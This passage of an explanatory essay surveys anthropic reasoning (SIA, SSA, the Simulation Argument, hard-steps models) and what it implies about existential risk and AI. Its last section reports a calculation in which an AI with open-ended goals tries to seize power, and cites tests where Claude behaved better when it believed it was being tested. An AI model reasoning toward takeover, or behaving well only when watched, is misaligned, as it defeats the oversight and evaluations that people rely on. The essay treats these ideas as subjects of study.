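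In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace concludes that all three rules "basically agree" that the filters ahead are larger than we would otherwise think. In the thesis, she acknowledges that SSA gives different results with some parameters, such as a narrow reference class. This exception matters because Bostrom uses a narrow reference class to avoid the Doomsday Argument.

### Hanson's acceptance and Armstrong's objection

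Hanson had relied on SIA to reject the Doomsday Argument. In *Very Bad News* (2010) he accepted Grace's reasoning, wrote that he would "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk, and became much keener on building better refuges.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong also accepted the argument at first, but later objected that it leaves out time. We know roughly when in cosmic history we live, so SIA should count only civilisations that reach our stage at about the same time as us, and those may not have had time to spread. Armstrong imagined a galaxy with no filter, where life develops slowly and then reaches our level on many planets at once. SIA favours this galaxy because it contains many civilisations like ours. Armstrong still suspected that SIA slightly increases the chance of doom.

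The strength of this objection depends on how plausible such a galaxy was to begin with. The example could include a third world in which 1,000 civilisations have just reached our stage and all of them will spread. If this world has a prior probability of 10% and the other two split the rest equally, then under SIA your civilisation's chance of spreading is about 18%. If the third world's prior is 0.1%, the chance is about 0.4%.

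A low prior seems reasonable. Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could colonise the galaxy in a couple of million years, so the civilisations would all have to appear within a few million years of one another, on planets whose ages differ by billions of years. Wilman and colleagues describe one process that might bring them closer together in time. Gamma-ray bursts, which can cause extinctions across large parts of a galaxy, have become less common, and may once have held life back everywhere. But even this process would have to synchronise civilisations very precisely.

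### What if civilisations spread between galaxies?

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) models the whole universe and takes into account when we exist. In the model, civilisations reach our stage at random places, at a rate set by a parameter γ. A fraction q of them later expand in all directions at speed v and occupy every galaxy they reach. SIA favours universes in which many civilisations reach our stage 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in space that is still unoccupied.

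The number of such civilisations is proportional to γ × e^(−γqv³s), where s is a constant that depends on cosmic history. The first γ gives more weight to universes where civilisations are common, while the exponential reduces the weight of universes that expanding civilisations have already filled. Olson and Ord are so uncertain about γ that they give every order of magnitude the same prior probability. Averaging over γ leaves a weight proportional to 1/(qv³). SIA therefore divides your prior for each value of q by q, and your prior for each speed v by v³.

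Suppose you are evenly split between a 90% and a 10% chance that a civilisation like ours will expand. Under SIA, the lower figure becomes nine times as likely as the higher one, which reduces your overall estimate from 50% to 18%. If expansion requires surviving several independent dangers that every civilisation faces, SIA makes you more pessimistic about surviving each of them. Olson and Ord conclude that the added risk of extinction is unavoidable.

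The effect on speed is much stronger. If you are undecided between maximum speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light, SIA makes you 99.9% sure of the lower one. Olson and Ord propose using this prediction as a test. If fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, that would discredit both the prediction and the pessimism about survival.

But an unsuccessful search for expanding civilisations weakens the test, because it changes the prediction. SIA favours slow expansion partly because it allows more civilisations, and we should be able to see some of them. By Olson and Ord's formula, if astronomers would already have noticed a tenth of the expanding civilisations whose light has reached us, the 99.9% falls to about 88%. If they would have noticed half, it falls to about 63%. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction existing observations would have revealed, so fast spacecraft might be only mild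 evidence against SIA. An empty sky doesn't change the estimate of q. Only our own successful expansion would restore that estimate, and by then it would be too late to help us.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a simpler model of technologies that spread by themselves and leave no room for observers like us. Its only parameters are how often a galaxy produces such a technology, how fast the technology spreads, and when the first ones could appear. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one galaxy in a million producing one would be enough to fill half the universe by today. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

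Kipping argues that SIA "tacitly" supports the existence of such technologies. SIA favours a universe crowded with civilisations, but we don't see one, so something must be suppressing observers. If these technologies appear in proportion to the number of civilisations, SIA most favours a universe that is about 63% full. That leaves room for many civilisations while still allowing them to arise often.

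Kipping acknowledges that other explanations are possible. One is Grace's late filter, since a universe full of short-lived civilisations could look silent to us. Both explanations could also be true. In Olson and Ord's model, civilisations can be so common that even if each has only a tiny chance of expanding, the ones that do fill much of the universe.

### The Simulation Argument

All these calculations assume that a civilisation that has spread contains nobody in our position. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, gives a reason to doubt this. An advanced civilisation might have enough computing power to run a great many detailed simulations of people like its ancestors. If such simulations can be conscious, most people with experiences like ours could be living in them. Bostrom argues that at least one of these statements is true:

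1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument uses a formula for the fraction of people like us who live in simulations:

fraction simulated = (fP × fI × N) / (fP × fI × N + 1)

Here fP is the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, fI is the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and N is the average number each of them runs. The 1 represents a civilisation's original history. If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those wants to run simulations, and each runs a million, there are 100 simulated histories for every original one. About 99% of people like us are then in simulations. Unless fP or fI is extremely small (the first or second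 statement), almost all people like us are in simulations.

The formula assumes that original histories are about equally populous. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A patch for the simulation argument*, point out that most people could live outside simulations even if most civilisations ran them, because a few civilisations might remain at the earlier stage for an enormously long time. They propose two repairs. One assumes that the length of this stage doesn't vary by a vast factor, and the other uses what we know about our own position in history.

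Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from this fraction to your own situation. If a fraction x of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no evidence about whether you are one of them, your probability of living in a simulation should be x. The same reasoning applies to the dungeon with blue cells.

The Doomsday Argument needs a stronger assumption than the Simulation Argument's indifference principle, because it treats you as a random draw from all humans even though you already know which century you live in. You can therefore accept the indifference principle and still reject the Doomsday Argument. You could resist the Simulation Argument by denying that simulated people would have evidence like yours.

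### Does SIA favour a late filter or a simulation?

Bostrom's argument doesn't establish which of the three statements is true. SIA strongly favours the third, because a universe full of simulations contains far more people in our position. Mark Xu, writing up interviews with Carl Shulman, used this to reply to Grace. Both only ask what SIA implies, without endorsing it.

Their reply changes the example with 1,000 planets. One civilisation spreads in each world. Suppose that it runs a million simulations, each with as many people as a planet at our stage:

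| Populations in our position | One planet reaches our stage | 1,000 planets reach our stage |
|---|---|---|
| Outside simulations | 1 | 1,000 |
| In simulations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability of this world under SIA | 49.98% | 50.02% |

SIA now barely distinguishes between the two worlds, and the probability that you live in a simulation is about 99.95%. Doubting that simulated people could be conscious does little to avoid this conclusion. Even if you start with a one-in-a-thousand chance that they could be, SIA raises it to about two in three, because there would be so many of them.

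Xu and Shulman consider a more extreme case, in which an expanding civilisation simulates a trillion times as many people in our position as a late-filter universe would contain. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one. A comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which models expanding civilisations, likewise reports that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us.

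This is a strong reply, because SIA supports Grace's argument and the simulation hypothesis in the same way. It would be arbitrary to count the people on 1,000 doomed planets and ignore a much larger number in simulations. But the reply offers little comfort about our own future. Simulating a civilisation that has filled many galaxies would take far more computing power than simulating an early one, so most simulations would probably end before anyone in them spread through space.

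Some people care mainly about what happens if we don't live in a simulation, because our choices could then affect the future of whole galaxies. They should set aside the simulated populations in the table. Outside simulations, there are still 1,000 populations like ours in the second world for every one in the first, so SIA again gives us a 0.2% chance of spreading. Someone who accepts SIA could therefore be almost certain that we live in a simulation and still plan for a late filter.

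## What can this reasoning tell us about when AI arrives and what it will do?

Hans Moravec, an early AI researcher, argued in 1976 that because evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, engineers, who can aim at it, should be able to produce it too. He compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that this argument ignores an observation selection effect.

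They compare two possibilities. In the first, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the second, it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000, because workable designs for intelligence are rare and no smooth path of small improvements leads to them. Either way, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved in their own ancestors. If the second possibility is true, our evolution was a fluke, and engineers can't count on repeating it.

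Even without such a fluke, copying evolution on a computer would take a huge amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at roughly 10^25. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10^16, and a century of progress at the usual rate would reach only the bottom of that range. Engineers could reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25. This leaves the looser argument that if evolution produced intelligence without extraordinary luck, building it is probably not extremely hard for engineers either.

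### Was our evolution a fluke?

SIA favours the first possibility by 10^1000 to one, because under that possibility there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Even if all the other evidence made the second possibility a trillion trillion times likelier, someone who accepts SIA should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on the first. But SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We live on a planet about 4.5 billion years old, and if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet that old.

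This applies the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence to biology, and anyone who distrusts that confidence in the original case should distrust it here too. Under SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved favours neither possibility, as long as the universe is large enough for someone to exist in both cases. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars, and the second possibility needs a universe vastly larger than that. If the second possibility were true in a smaller universe, there would probably be nobody, so our existence would count against it even under SSA.

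Some people have also tried to deny the selection effect altogether. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's attempt, which concerns the origin of life. He argues that the Earth was a typical Earth-like planet before life began, so what happened here is evidence about such planets in general, though only a single data point. But we consider the Earth because we live on it, not because anyone picked it in advance, and SSA and SIA differ on how to allow for that.

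Some evidence from evolution still counts under SSA. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once among their ancestors, but they needn't find that anything similar evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Getting from a primitive nervous system to these abilities therefore can't have been extraordinarily hard on Earth.

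The earlier and later stages are less certain. Nervous systems evolved only once, and the ancient worm may have had some lucky feature that all its descendants needed. Eyes, for instance, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins that the common ancestor already had. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last stage is hard, because humans may have prevented other species from reaching it by taking over the niche. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't easily learn to do anything else.

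### How many lucky steps could there have been?

In 1983 Carter noticed that humans took as long to evolve as the Earth stays habitable, to within a factor of about two. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter assumed that the time intelligence usually takes to evolve is unrelated to how long the Sun lasts, so it would be a coincidence if the two were about equal. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the Sun lasts, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

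This counts in favour of a fluke, but the same model limits how many lucky steps the fluke could have involved. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is then proportional to t^n. Suppose humans appeared when 80% of the Earth's habitable time had passed. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it appears at least this early is 0.8^n:

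| Hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as ours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | about 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

Hundreds of hard steps are therefore practically impossible. If there were only a handful, they would be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

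The model sets no upper limit on how hard any one step was. Hanson illustrated this with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. A lock that would normally take a million years then appears to take 12 to 18 minutes, about the same as one that would normally take ten hours. Likewise, a step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would produce the same timing as a much easier one.

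Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not "cripple" the evolutionary argument, since SIA supports it strongly and SSA perhaps moderately. The moderate support seems more useful, because it comes from evidence about animals and the dates of evolutionary events.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are about 840 million years apart on average, with gaps that differ by only a factor of two or three. This is roughly what Carter's model predicts. But if the early Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans, each may have appeared when slow geological changes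 allowed it. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved it.

If they are right, our late arrival is no longer a reason to think that intelligence is rare. Intelligence could still be rare, because the selection effect could hide an unlikely step. But geological delays wouldn't matter to engineers, who don't have to wait for a planet to become suitable.

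### Measuring AI directly

We now have much better evidence about how hard intelligence is to build. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that these systems complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers can be checked.

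No selection effect distorts these results, because we would be here to see them whether the systems succeeded or failed. Under both SSA and SIA, they are strong evidence that engineers can find workable algorithms for intelligence, and the evolutionary argument adds little to that evidence.

Forecasters mostly rely on this more direct kind of evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolations. None of these methods requires a rule such as SSA or SIA. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

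Some forecasts still use evolution to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to build human-level AI. They mostly leave out the selection effect. If intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, the limit is too low, because rerunning evolution successfully might mean simulating a vast number of planets.

### Do we live at the most influential time in history?

Philosophers have also asked whether people alive today could decide how the arrival of AI turns out, and with it the rest of history. On a view associated with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first superintelligence could fix civilisation's values permanently. If so, the people who build it or influence its builders would be among the most influential who ever live.

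In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that we are very unlikely to be among the most influential people ever. He measures influence by how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, SSA gives you a prior chance of one in a million trillion of being among the million most influential. With only 100 trillion people, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by about ten million to one. A medical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides evidence of about three to one. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about superintelligence could be so much stronger, and thinks it more likely that our reasoning has gone wrong.

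He adds that influence has grown over time as people have learned more. A well-educated European in 1600 knew nothing about most existential risks and had moral beliefs we would now reject. Our successors will probably know more than we do, so altruists may do better to invest their money and let later generations spend it.

Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive to fill the galaxy. People who call our time decisive usually mean that our survival is in doubt. If the present 7.7 billion people were the last, a million of them would be 1 in 7,700. Even a 10% chance of this would raise the prior to at least 1 in 77,000, about 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

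Toby Ord proposed a different prior in an online discussion, but MacAskill rejected it as too sensitive to the choice of reference class. He does accept that some simple facts should change our estimate a lot. The world economy can't keep growing even at 2% a year for 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to produce 10^19 times today's world output. So if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. This largely overcomes the tiny prior, but it leaves open the narrower question of whether our own century matters more than the next few.

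MacAskill has since become less sceptical. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from the details of particular trends had made better predictions than those who expected things to continue as usual, citing COVID-19, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years are unusual because AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

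### Is our importance a sign of early extinction?

If we are as important as we seem, that may itself be evidence that humanity will go extinct early. In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), Mogensen supposes that the total number of humans will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion. In both cases, the 10 billion who live through the present dangerous period are the most important, because they can affect whether everyone else exists. They make up 10% of the smaller total but only 0.01% of the larger one. Under SSA, being one of them favours the smaller total by a thousand to one, which raises a 5% chance of early extinction to 98%.

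Mogensen leans towards another response, which is to doubt that we can affect the risk of extinction at all. We would then be no more important than most people, and our position would not be surprising even if humanity had a long future. It would be little comfort to suppose instead that the danger never passes, since a constant risk of 15% per century gives a more than 50% chance of extinction within 450 years.

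SIA cancels the original Doomsday Argument, but Mogensen holds that it can't also cancel the argument from your importance. SIA favours the larger total number of people by a thousand to one. You also know that you occupy a place in history that somebody would occupy under either total, and this favours the smaller total by the same factor. Knowing your place in history already implies that you were born early, so your birth rank adds nothing. But it doesn't imply that you are important, so he treats your importance as new evidence for the smaller total.

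The numbers in his example don't support that last step:

| | 100 billion humans in all | 100 trillion humans in all |
|---|---|---|
| Important people | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Their share of all humans | 10% | 0.01% |
| Their share of the first 100 billion humans | 10% | 10% |

If you know that you are among the 100 billion people who exist under either total, your chance of being important is 10% under both, so learning that you are important favours neither total. The argument therefore adds nothing to the Doomsday Argument. SSA raises the estimate to 98% from your birth rank alone, and SIA leaves it at 5%. Neither result requires us to think that we are powerless.

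### Strange delays and artificial observers

Karlin suggested in 2025 that the anthropic shadow could be visible in the development of AI. If advanced AI would kill everyone, anyone still alive should find that strange events have kept delaying it.

Thomas's reasoning about eruptions suggests an objection. Suppose a freak event has delayed advanced AI in 10 of 1,000 worlds. If such AI is deadly, only those 10 still have people in them, while all 1,000 do if it is safe. Either way, 10 worlds have people with a delay in their history, so under SIA a delay is no evidence that AI is deadly. SSA can give a different answer if we take our survival for granted, but that depends on the reference class, as it did for eruptions. METR's results also leave little delay to explain.

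It also matters whether AI systems are observers. If they are in your reference class, then under SSA the fact that you are human is evidence against a future with very many of them, as in the Doomsday Argument. You could avoid this conclusion by leaving AI systems out of the class or by denying that they are conscious, but it would be odd to discover that machines can't be conscious just by noticing that you are human. Under SIA, an AI system that knows it is an AI doesn't affect your estimate, because it isn't in your situation. It would count only if its experiences were like yours, as a simulated person's might be.

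### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

An AI could also apply this reasoning to itself. Habdank (2026) explains in *A testable framework for AI alignment* that Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for one way this might happen. An AI with easily satisfied goals might think it is quite likely in a simulation, and so behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward.

Modest goals matter because they limit what the AI could gain by seizing power if its world is real. Suppose it thinks it has a 99% chance of being in a simulation, where it gets nothing if it tries to seize power. If cooperating would achieve 90% of what it wants whether or not it is in a simulation, cooperating is better than a 1% chance of achieving everything. But if its goals are open-ended, control of the real world might be worth a million times as much to it as cooperating. A 1% chance of control would then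 be worth 10,000 times as much, so it would still try to seize power.

Some evidence suggests that similar beliefs affect today's systems. Habdank cites stress tests in which the AI model Claude behaved better when it said it thought it was being tested than when it said it thought the situation was real. But although an AI can often guess what its testers want, it may have no idea what the creators of a simulated universe would reward. Hanson has argued that the possibility of being simulated gives people some reason to be more selfish and to plan less for the future.

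Habdank proposes to fill this gap by giving AI systems a worldview in which the simulation exists to develop humanity and would end if humanity died out. This is still a proposal for experiments, and Habdank acknowledges that the most dangerously misaligned systems may be the least likely to accept that worldview.
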